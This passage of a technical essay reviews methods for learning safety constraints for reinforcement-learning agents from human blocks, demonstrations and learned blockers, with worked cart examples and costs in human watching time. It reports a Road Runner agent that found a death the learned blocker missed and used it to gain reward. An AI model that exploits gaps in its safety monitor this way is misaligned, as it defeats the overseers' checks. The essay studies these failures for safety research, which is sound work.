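But suppose the floor is also painted yellow at the two places where the supervisor intervened. "Forbid yellow floor" fits the same labels and lets the cart drive through an unpainted back door into people. One label from an unpainted place with people would distinguish the two rules, but no number of labels from the crossing would. The labels are the same whether or not the back door is safe, so no method that relies on them can be right in both cases.

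### Misses against false alarms

The first rule never forbids an untried pair, so it has the most misses, while the second has the most false alarms. A learner can also take a position in between, by estimating the probability $p$ that a pair is constrained and forbidding it above some threshold. If a false alarm costs $F$ in lost return and a miss costs $M$ in harm, forbidding has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and permitting has an expected cost of $pM$. The learner should therefore forbid the pair when

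$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

At the back door, $F$ is 1 because a false alarm sends the cart down the aisle instead. If the harm counts as 1,000 units of return, the threshold is about 0.1%. An untried pair with a 10% prior is far above it. With the numbers from the earlier calculation, the probability is still 2.2% after the supervisor has stayed silent on the pair once. After three silences it falls to 0.09%, just below the threshold, unless the supervisor has a blind spot.

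A hard constraint corresponds to an infinite $M$, so any positive probability of a violation is enough to forbid a pair. An agent that estimated these probabilities honestly could take almost no actions, because it could rarely rule out a violation completely. Anyone who learns a hard constraint from data therefore accepts some nonzero chance of missing a violation, whether or not they choose that chance explicitly.

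### How many checks a safety claim needs

How could a developer show that misses are rare enough? One way is to take the finished agent, draw $N$ of its actions at random, and have the supervisor check each one. Let $q$ be the miss rate, the fraction of the agent's actions that are constrained although the learned set permits them. The probability that $N$ independent checks find no miss is $(1-q)^N$. The 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

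$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After 300 checks without a miss, the developer can claim a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

This is much too high for long episodes. The probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is at most $1{,}000\,q$, so keeping it to 1% requires a miss rate of 1 in 100,000. That takes about 300,000 checks, or 67 hours of uninterrupted labelling at the measured 0.8 seconds per action.

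If the supervisor finds one miss, the limit rises to about $4.7/N$, and the same claim needs about 474,000 checks. In practice the developer would probably correct the learned set instead, but that may change the agent's behaviour, so the count has to start again. If the supervisor overlooks a random 20% of constrained pairs, the claim needs about 375,000 checks with no misses found. If the supervisor always overlooks the same 20%, no number of their checks is enough.

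Consecutive steps of one run resemble each other, so they are not independent checks. The developer can count whole runs instead. If 300 independent runs of 1,000 steps contain no violation, the probability of a violation per run is below about 1%, but the supervisor still has to watch all 300,000 steps.

The calculation holds only if the checks sample actions the same way deployment will. If a fraction $\rho$ of the actions in deployment come from situations that the checks never sampled, the best available upper bound on the miss rate is about $\rho + 3/N$. To support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 100,000, $\rho$ must also be below 1 in 100,000. For a cart whose checks all come from the crossing, the ramp and the aisle, $\rho$ is zero until the cart starts using the back door, and then it may be close to 1. Labels from the training phase usually don't cover actions as they will occur in deployment,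 because the agent was still exploring and the supervisor was still turning it back.

Training labels have another weakness as evidence. The learner chose its constraint set because it fits those labels, so the fit is no surprise. Suppose the learner picks from $H$ candidate sets, and call a candidate bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs. A bad candidate fits $N$ independent labels with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$, so the probability that any bad candidate fits them all is at most $He^{-\varepsilon N}$. To bring this down to 5%, the learner needs

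$$N \ge \frac{\ln H + 3}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a single candidate, this is the same as the rule for fresh checks. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, which allow $2^8 = 256$ constraint sets. Reaching an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 100,000 then requires about 850,000 labels. With 20 features and no restriction on how they combine, it requires about 73 billion. Premise 2 can therefore hold with few labels only if the designer has excluded nearly all the candidates beforehand, for example by choosing a short list of relevant features.

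### What demonstrations add

A demonstration is a run in which an expert does the task safely. It labels some pairs as permitted but none as forbidden. If the cart has only one demonstration, down the aisle, then four of its 11 steps are labelled and $2^7 = 128$ constraint sets remain possible.

The cart can learn more if it assumes that the expert wanted the same reward and got as much of it as safety allowed. Each of the three shorter routes must then contain at least one constrained step, or the expert would have taken it. That leaves 3 possibilities for the crossing, 3 for the ramp and 7 for the back door, which combine into 3 × 3 × 7 = 63 possible constraint sets. All of them rule out the back door, although neither the cart nor the expert went there. The cart could not have learned this from interventions on the routes it tried.

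However, the inference fails if the expert didn't know about the back door or just liked the aisle. A demonstration also shows only that something on the route the expert didn't take is forbidden, while a block at the edge of the crossing identifies the forbidden step.

A correction provides some evidence of both kinds, because it interrupts one behaviour and demonstrates another. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, separates the two. Comparing the corrected behaviour with what it replaced was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while the order of the states leading up to the intervention was good for predicting further corrections. *BEE* (2026) also uses the variation between corrections. The robot has little freedom to deviate when people correct the same proposal consistently, and more when their corrections vary.

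Not every correction is about safety. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports real human data that contradict the common assumption that people react only to how bad the current action is. Its proposed model also includes the agent's progress over a short horizon. A learner that treats an intervention against slow progress as a safety label will wrongly mark a safe action as unsafe.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

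Inverse constrained reinforcement learning makes the argument from the expert's choices quantitative. It assumes a known reward and an expert who usually, but not always, picks good runs. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a run $\tau$ under constraint set $C$ is

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C}$$

if the run avoids $C$, and zero otherwise. Here $r(\tau)$ is the run's return, $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks the best run, and $Z_C$ adds up $e^{\beta r}$ over all permitted runs. Forbidding a run that the expert did not take makes $Z_C$ smaller and the demonstrations more likely. The effect is largest for runs with high returns.

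With $\beta = 1$ and nothing forbidden, the cart's expert takes the aisle with probability 5.4%. This rises to 9% if the crossing is forbidden, to 27% if the ramp is too, and to 100% if the back door is as well. An earlier method by Scobee and Sastry builds the constraint set greedily in this way, each time adding the pair that raises the likelihood most. Also forbidding the back door makes one demonstration 3.7 times as likely, and ten independent ones about 500,000 times as likely. If the expert simply likes the aisle, the resulting confidence in that constraint is unfounded, and more demonstrations increase it.

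Going through pairs one at a time is impractical for a robot with continuous states. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that outputs a number near 1 for permitted pairs and near 0 for constrained ones. The method alternates between two steps. First, the agent learns in a simulator to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraints. Then a network update raises $\zeta$ on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the pairs the agent visits. Pairs that the agent visits but the expert avoids gradually become forbidden. An extra term pulls $\zeta$ towards 1 everywhere, which favours the smallest constraint set that explains the demonstrations. Pairs that neither visits therefore tend to stay permitted, as under the first rule.

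The target is a hard constraint, but the network's output never quite reaches 1, so the agent trains under a soft constraint with a very small threshold. The agent also has to commit violations to learn from them, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a road.

In tests with two simulated robots, a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant", the true constraint closed off the area behind the starting point, where the robots could move most easily. The method matched the expert on both. The constraints learned from the ant also transferred to a different robot with a different reward, and to an ant with two disabled legs. Two simpler baselines also had zero violations after the transfer, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraints, probably because they forbade too much. Zero violations are therefore weak evidence of a good learned constraint set unless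 the reward is also reasonable.

### A safe set when the expert's reward is unknown

The argument from the expert's choices fails if the expert's goal is unknown. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* instead uses only the fact that the demonstrations were safe. The method describes each policy by its discounted average features, such as how much time a car spends at high speed or close to other cars. It assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features and has an upper limit.

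Suppose one safe driver spends 2 minutes per trip in zone A and none in zone B, and another does the reverse. Whatever the true weights are, a driver who spends 1 minute in each has a cost halfway between theirs, and so is also within the limits. In general, any policy whose average features are a weighted average of the demonstrators' features is safe. The paper also proves that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside this set, there are costs that fit all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. For example, a driver who spends 2 minutes in A and 1 in B may well be safe, but this can't be inferred from the demonstrations.

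The guarantee holds only if the features capture the true costs and the averages are exact. Estimating the averages from a limited number of runs introduces a margin of error. If each pair has its own feature and the constraints are hard, the method permits only pairs that appear in some demonstration, so it reduces to the second rule.

The demonstrations also have to be diverse for the learned policy to earn a good return. If the experts are optimal for varied rewards, the learned set will contain the best safe policy once there are enough demonstrations. The number needed to guarantee this depends on how many corners the true safe set has. With 100 corners and a 5% chance of falling short, the paper's formula gives about 15,000 demonstrations. This is a worst case, and about 200 were enough for high returns in a simulated four-way intersection.

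The car in that simulation learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight. In another test, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. Every policy the optimiser found inside the learned set was safe. When it found none, the car waited in front of the intersection, which gave a return of zero. Methods that instead inferred a reward from the demonstrations usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

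Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, also start by permitting only what experts did. Their method covers the demonstrated pairs with boxes in feature space and forbids everything outside them, which gives rules that a person can read. It then removes rules that the agent rarely breaks during training, because a real constraint should prevent the agent from getting some reward. In a small navigation example, this leaves a single rule. Removing rules makes the set easier to understand but brings it closer to permitting whatever nobody has blocked, and a removed rule could matter when the agent has a different goal.

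Baert and colleagues use the same convexity argument, claiming that a union of boxes is convex. This is false in general, and the two boxes in their example form an L-shape, which is not convex. The safety guarantee therefore doesn't carry over, and the only support for the method is experimental. The results below come from a simulated point robot that either drives to a goal or pushes a box to one.

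| Constraints learned from | Task in deployment | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing | Driving | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Driving | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The constraints learned from the pushing task are so strict that the driving robot does almost nothing. Those learned from the driving task double the cost in the pushing task without increasing reward. Both tasks have the same kind of hazards, so these differences come from which behaviour the learner happened to observe.

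### Constraints shared across several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, learn one constraint from expert demonstrations of many tasks with known rewards. They treat learning as a game in which one player looks for high-reward policies that satisfy the current constraint, and the other looks for the constraint that best separates those policies from the expert's. For a single task, they prove that the resulting policy earns at least the expert's reward, and that any violations beyond the expert's shrink towards zero as training continues. The learned constraint may still be far too strict, because forbidding everything the expert did not do is an easy way to separate the expert's policy from the others.

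Demonstrations of more tasks narrow down the constraint set. In the cart example, the aisle demonstration left 63 possible sets. Suppose the expert also delivers a parcel to a bench at the edge of the crossing. The first step towards the crossing must then be permitted, so the second is the constrained one, and 21 sets remain. A further delivery to a shelf just inside the back door, two steps along that route, leaves three.

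These last three differ on whether the constrained step on the ramp is the first, the second or both, and a safe expert never enters the ramp to show which. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that this is a general feature of learning constraints from safe demonstrations, which recovers the states from which failure is inevitable rather than the failures themselves. As with labels on whole runs, the learned constraint keeps the cart off the ramp, but which states make failure inevitable depends on the machine. A cart with better brakes might be able to stop on the ramp and reverse, so the constraint would forbid the ramp unnecessarily. A heavier cart might be bound to fail from states that the learned set doesn't include.

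In Kim and colleagues' theory, identifying a constraint completely requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be able to earn a higher reward by violating the constraint. They consider this too demanding, and also prove a weaker result about average performance on new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks needed for this guarantee grows with the square of the ratio of episode length to permitted error. For 1,000 steps and an error of 0.01 violations per episode, this gives at least 40 billion tasks, ignoring constants and a logarithm. The bound shows that a constraint can generalise to new tasks, but it doesn't help in deciding how many tasks to collect.

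Ten tasks were enough in a simulated maze, where an ant-like robot had to learn from demonstrations where the walls were. A network trained on one task inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs didn't work either, but one network trained on all ten tasks recovered approximately the right walls.

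### Learning from safe data alone

Most of these methods let the agent break the constraints in a simulator while it learns. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations and a known reward. The method learns from the demonstrations a model of how the robot moves. It makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the outcomes with the model, and keeps the changes that would have led to a higher reward than the expert's. If the expert was optimal, each of these changes must break a constraint somewhere, since otherwise the expert would have made it. The method treats these predicted runs as examples of forbidden behaviour.

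The proof assumes a perfectly optimal expert and an exact model. It also shows only that a violation happens somewhere in the simulated run, while training raises the average constraint value over all the run's steps, so harmless steps can be given higher values too. The model is most reliable close to the demonstrations, so the method probably wouldn't learn constraints that apply far from them.

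In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the main baseline, which also had access to unsafe data. When a planner used the learned maps, it violated the true constraint on 4% to 9% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for the baseline. The controller caused some of these violations, because it cut across corners in three of the mazes even with the true map.

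In five tasks with more complex robots, the method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than the baseline. The largest reduction was from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000-step episode, which is still about 280 times the rate of 1 in 100,000 derived above.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train an agent to favour familiar states instead of estimating a constraint set. They argue that methods which judge whole runs can count an entire run as unsafe because of one unfamiliar step, or rate a run highly despite several doubtful steps because its reward is high enough. Their agent estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states it receives a penalty, and a limit based on a demonstrated state caps the value it assigns to its actions. It still has a reason to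 return to familiar states, because its reward resumes there.

People steering by keyboard provided 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Costs were 30% to 92% lower than with unconstrained learning. The results for a task in which a car has to reach the right button show the trade-off between cost and reward.

| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learner | 19.5 | 299.3 |
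| Papadopoulos and Vouros's method | −3.8 | 70.1 |
| VICRL, which infers a distribution over constraints | −14.1 | 34.7 |
| Human demonstrator | 14.1 | 0 |

It is uncertain which of the two constrained learners had the lower cost, because each cost is an average over three training runs and the standard deviation for Papadopoulos and Vouros's method was 73. But neither learner came close to the human on both measures. In a simpler task, driving to a goal, Papadopoulos and Vouros's method reduced the cost from 49.2 to 34.2, but the reward fell from 27.5 to 5.3, less than half of the human's 11.4. The demonstrators had a cost of zero in all four tasks, and no learner did so in any of them.

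## How many hours of human watching a learned blocker needs

A more direct test of premise 2 is to have a person label actions for a few hours, train a blocker on the labels and count the harmful actions it fails to block. Saunders and colleagues did this with three Atari games in 2017, in the early experiment that defined the scheme. They chose what would count as a catastrophe in each game, because losing at Atari does no real harm.

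| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

The supervisor didn't have to be good at the games, only to see when a catastrophe was about to happen, because a player can avert all three catastrophes at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past the paddle.

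### From the human to the blocker

William Saunders and Girish Sastry supervised a new agent themselves for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and blocked its catastrophic actions. Then they paused the game and trained the blocker, a neural network that takes the current screen and the proposed action and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The blocker then replaced them, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. This scheme never removes the blocker, so the results describe an agent with the blocker still running.

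The blocker stops every action that scores above a threshold. A developer can start with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raise it until the agent can learn the game. This favours false alarms over misses, but the agent's ability to learn doesn't show how many catastrophes the blocker still misses. Checking the threshold against the labelled catastrophes reveals some misses, but not those that look unlike anything in the labels.

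The blocker also needs a replacement for each action it stops. In Pong it moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it carried out the agent's action without firing. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the blocker always let through the action with the lowest score, so the agent always had an action available. On the ramp, where the only action is constrained, this rule would let the cart roll on.

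Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Behind the blocker, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still played well. The blocker also saved a lot of labour. In a 2018 summary, Saunders and colleagues report that it took 4 hours to label about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders, and estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. (This estimate works if the agent needs one label for every four frames. With a label for every frame, it would be 500 hours.)

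The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not seen in training. Saunders and colleagues tried it on agents with other network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It kept all of them out of the zone. The last agent is the most convincing test, because it had been trained to do what the blocker had to prevent. Still, the constraint in Pong is a single line on the screen, which a network can learn from few examples.

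### The agent that profited from dying

Road Runner has a more varied constraint, because the player is running from a coyote and can get caught in many ways. The agent also has an incentive to get caught, since dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets it repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than on Level 2.

An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the deaths in its training data. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

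The agent did not need any notion of a blocker to get around it, because training works as a search for actions the blocker misses. An agent that explores at random will try many ways of dying. The blocker stops most of them, but the reward reinforces any profitable one that gets through. The labels come from the first few hours, before the agent had found these behaviours, so a blocker can do well on held-out labels and still fail millions of frames later.

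Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. To find the wrong labels, they reviewed episodes and looked for frames where the blocker disagreed with the human label. They can't have checked every label in that time, since this would have meant about 17 frames per second. Correcting the labels was probably the best use of human time in the experiment, although one retrained blocker is not much evidence for a general rule.

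Even after the correction, the agent died about once every 10,000 frames. At that rate, it would die about 1,600 times in another 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues call the overall result a mixed success, which seems right because the labels were enough for two simple constraints but not for a moderately complicated one.

### Forgetting, and when to freeze the policy

In Pong, the blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, but the agent kept trying about once every 100 episodes, long after it had mastered the game. This happens because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the zone, its new experience contains no examples of entering it. Further updates gradually change how the network rates that action, until the agent tries it again and the penalty trains it to avoid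 the zone again. The blocker doesn't have this problem because it is no longer being trained.

To check this, Saunders and colleagues varied the learning rate and whether the policy was stochastic or deterministic. A stochastic policy picks actions at random according to the network's probabilities, while a deterministic one always takes the most probable action. The learning rate sets how much each update changes the network, and a rate of zero freezes it.

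| Policy | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Deterministic | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Stochastic | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 (0) |

Random choice was not the main cause, because switching to a deterministic policy while the network was still learning made the problem worse. This is probably because a deterministic agent repeats the catastrophic action whenever that action becomes the most probable one. Freezing the network reduced the attempts under both the random and the deterministic policy.

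This suggests that a policy that must act without a blocker should be frozen and deterministic. A frozen but stochastic policy would still attempt about three catastrophes in 1,000 episodes. But freezing also preserves any fault the network has at that moment. In the agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. A developer who froze it at a bad moment would deploy an agent that had forgotten the constraint and could no longer relearn it. The developer should therefore test the exact version that was frozen, and test again after any later update, even one meant to fix something unrelated.

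### What a labelled catastrophe costs

How much human time does a blocker need? Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the supervisor needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of labelled catastrophes the blocker needs. In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough:

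$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ s} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Each labelled catastrophe thus cost a little over two minutes of watching. After about 200,000 frames, however, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. At that rate a single labelled catastrophe costs 22 hours. If the agent had been this careful from the start, for example because it had trained in a similar environment before, the same 120 examples would have taken

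$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

of watching around the clock, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. All this would be for a constraint that a person can explain in one sentence.

As the agent becomes more careful, the human has to watch longer to collect each new example for the blocker. The human can only block what the agent attempts, and each block comes with a penalty that teaches the agent not to attempt it again. The shortage of examples wouldn't matter if the agent stayed careful, but it can forget what it learned, and safety then depends entirely on a blocker that may have been trained on too few examples.

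Saunders and colleagues had this problem in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left, and after they had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It never went under the other two barriers, so they had nothing to label there. They estimated that waiting for it to go there would have taken 70 hours. Instead they started some episodes in the centre or on the right, and 4 hours were enough. This worked because they knew where the other barriers were, and a supervisor can't choose to start an agent near a hazard they don't know about.

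The formula treats all catastrophes as one kind. If there are several kinds, and the blocker needs $N_k$ examples of kind $k$, the same hours of watching can supply all of them, so the cost is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \max_k \, (\rho_k N_k) .$$

The kind of catastrophe with the largest product determines how many hours are needed, and it will often be the rarest kind. The cart never tries the back door during training, so $\rho$ is infinite for that pair and no amount of watching is enough. A catastrophe deep inside a long game poses a similar problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would require a year or more of human watching, and at 0.8 seconds per frame it would take two and a half years. They conclude that their implementation would not scale to such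 games.

Labelling faster would still leave at least 14 of the 110 days, because the paper assumes that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation.

Another approach is to make the agent seek out catastrophes, so that $\rho$ is small. This is a good idea in a game, but on a real machine every example requires the supervisor to stop an actual attempt in time. A supervisor who succeeds 99% of the time has about a 70% chance of letting at least one of 120 through ($1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70$). The remedies that look most useful for real machines therefore try to get informative labels without dangerous attempts.

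### Learning a model of the environment

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a blocker with an agent that learns a model to predict what its actions will do and uses it to plan. The agent planned with model predictive control, picking the best of several random action sequences. A person blocked unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps, after which a trained blocker took over. Successful runs from this stage were the starting point for a model-free agent, which learns from reward without a model.

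The researchers compared blockers trained on data from model-based and model-free agents in Island Navigation, a small grid world where the agent must avoid water. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe actions that the blocker stops, and precision is the share of blocked actions that were unsafe.

| Labelled steps | Model-based: recall | Model-based: precision | Model-free: recall | Model-free: precision |
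|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 69% | 98% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 80% | 100% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Recall alone can be a misleading measure of a blocker. The model-free blocker trained on 750 labels stopped every unsafe action, but its precision was 52% and its overall accuracy 55%, so it must also have stopped almost nine in ten safe actions. The model-based data produced a better blocker for the same amount of human labelling, and Prakash and colleagues attribute this to more varied exploration.

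With blockers trained on 1,000 steps, the full method reduced the number of catastrophes in Island Navigation from 157 to 22, compared with a model-free agent that also had a blocker. In a second grid world, catastrophes fell from 54 to 7. Some catastrophes remained in Island Navigation even though the blocker had 100% recall on its test set, presumably because the agent reached situations that the test set didn't contain. The experiments also provide little evidence about larger problems. The second grid has 16 squares and four actions, so a supervisor could label all 64 square-action pairs in under a minute.

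### Asking about things that never happened

A model can also generate runs for the supervisor to judge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version of this ReQueST. It looks for a hypothetical run $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the run according to the learned model, $J$ measures how useful a label would be, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the run has to be. There are four versions of $J$. They favour runs on which several reward networks disagree, runs with a high predicted reward, runs with a low predicted reward, and runs unlike those the supervisor has already judged.

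Runs with a low predicted reward provide examples of danger without exposing anyone to it, so $\rho$ no longer depends on how careful the agent is. Runs with a high predicted reward can reveal exploits before deployment. These might include something like the corner trick in Road Runner, which the supervisor could label before an agent had gained reward from it.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task with a goal and a trap in opposite corners. The agent started next to the goal in training and near the trap in the test. Methods that used human feedback only on real runs never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST identified all unsafe states, and its agent never crashed.

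This seems to solve the back-door problem, but the task was unusually favourable. A state was a position on the map, so the method could query any point, and a simulated user knew the right answer for each. The low setting of $\lambda$ that made this possible was critical to success, but in a car-racing game with images, the method did best when the runs had to be realistic. A cart with a camera would have to generate a picture of what lies behind a door that nobody has opened. If the picture showed an empty yard, the supervisor would truthfully label it safe. DeepMind's post on the same work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), acknowledges that a good model can be hard to get for visual environments with complex dynamics. Training the model may also involve visiting unsafe states, since Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random actions.

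Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, which had a cliff edge around it in one version. Twenty contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring safely to provide data for the model. Judging hypothetical runs took another 10 hours. In the cliff version, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the contractors' mistakes caused all of them. Removing the unsafe runs from the data did not significantly change the agent's safety in the test.

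The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary learner ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. The comparison doesn't include a blocker, so it can't show which approach is better for a given amount of labour.

Most of the human time thus went into teaching the agent how the arena works rather than what is dangerous. This may still be worthwhile, because a developer can reuse the model. If ten tasks in the same arena each needed 10 hours of judgements, the average would be 26 hours per task instead of 170. The method also lets people work in parallel and away from the machine. However, Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous, and in one round interface delays gave contractors mild motion sickness.

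The method also depends on states that are recognisably close to danger. A robot carrying a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there may be no near-accidents for people to demonstrate.

### Watching only when it matters

An agent spends much of its time far from any danger, and a supervisor could take a break then. Suppose a program selects 1% of the steps for human attention, and the agent attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps. If the selected steps include every attempt, the 110 days of watching shrink to about 27 hours. If they include only 90% of the attempts, collecting 120 labelled catastrophes takes about 30 hours, but around 13 others happen with nobody watching. Saunders and colleagues therefore require that such a program never miss a new kind of catastrophe. It must either block the action itself or make sure the human is watching. If the task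 can wait, the program can block anything unfamiliar and let the supervisor judge the action later.

Many selection methods use the agent's uncertainty, which is a poor guide to danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from a driving simulator. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right and a human wanted to intervene, but the uncertainty estimate gave no warning. In the other, the estimate triggered a request for help on a curve that the agent could already handle.

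Their own method, AIM, learns when the expert would step in. It trains a function to output −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for agent actions that differ enough from the expert's, and calls the expert when the output is above a threshold. The calls become rarer as the agent improves. AIM improved takeover cost and learning efficiency by 40% compared with the uncertainty-based Thrifty-DAgger. However, the expert still has to watch the first runs in full, and AIM calls the expert when it predicts a disagreement, even though the disagreement may be harmless. A 40% saving is also small next to the 600-fold increase in human time that a careful agent causes in Pong.

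### Robots that correct themselves

*UniIntervene* (2026) reports a larger reduction in human effort, using a program that monitors whether a robot is making progress and guides it back towards a promising state when it isn't. On five real tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the program reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. But it targets runs that are safe but unproductive. It would not stop a cart that drives straight over the crossing, because the cart is making progress. The paper says that people are still needed for rare or unsafe failures.

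Reducing interventions is easier than reducing safety labels, because people often intervene just to speed up slow progress. In *Q-OIL*, eight people controlled a simulated robot for about 40,000 of 200,000 steps. They were helping it learn, whereas Saunders and Sastry blocked only catastrophes. If one in ten interventions concerned safety, a blocker that needs 120 labelled catastrophes would require 1,200 interventions, and someone would have to pick out the safety ones.

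*UniIntervene++*, the successor system, reduced human control to 0.77% of training steps, compared with 14.3% for the best alternative. Over half of all steps were still assisted, but most of that assistance was automatic. The remaining human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the robot might enter unsafe states. These takeovers are probably cleaner safety labels than ordinary interventions, but there are few of them. In the USB insertion task, a person controlled roughly 170 of about 18,000 steps.

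The 0.77% also leaves out the time a supervisor spent watching without taking control. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task, and someone presumably had to be ready to take over throughout. In towel folding, the human controlled 0.00% of steps to two decimal places, so the supervision produced almost no examples a blocker could learn from.

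## Optimising the task inside the learned constraint set

Premise 3 is that an agent optimising the task under the learned constraint set respects that set. We can test this premise alone by assuming that the learned set contains exactly the cart's three constrained pairs. The simplest way to use the set is a mask, which removes the forbidden actions at each step so that the agent picks the best remaining action.

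Masking actions is not enough, as the ramp example showed. The mask lets the cart onto the ramp and then removes the only action available, but the cart keeps rolling because its brakes don't work on the ramp.

Planning ahead with the mask in place helps only if the planner treats a dead end as a violation, whatever the returns are. If it treats the ramp as just a place where the run ends, the ramp has a return of −1 and the cart takes the aisle, which has a return of 6. But if building works lengthen the aisle to 12 steps, the aisle's return falls to −2 and the cart drives onto the ramp again.

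### Removing the way into a trap

The agent can do this by working backwards from the forbidden pairs. Let $F_0 = \hat{C}$ and repeat two steps:

$$D_k = \{s : (s,a) \in F_k \text{ for every action } a\},$$

$$F_{k+1} = F_k \cup \{(s,a) : T(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s' \in D_k\}.$$

$D_k$ contains the trap states, which have no permitted action left, and $F_{k+1}$ also forbids every action that could lead to one of them. The computation stops when a round finds no new trap state, which must happen eventually if the number of states is finite.

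Suppose the cart can reverse everywhere except on the ramp. Then $D_0$ contains only the ramp, and $F_1$ adds the step from the depot onto it. The depot still has three other exits, so the next round adds nothing. With a mask built from $F_1$, the cart always has a permitted action, and its best return is 6.

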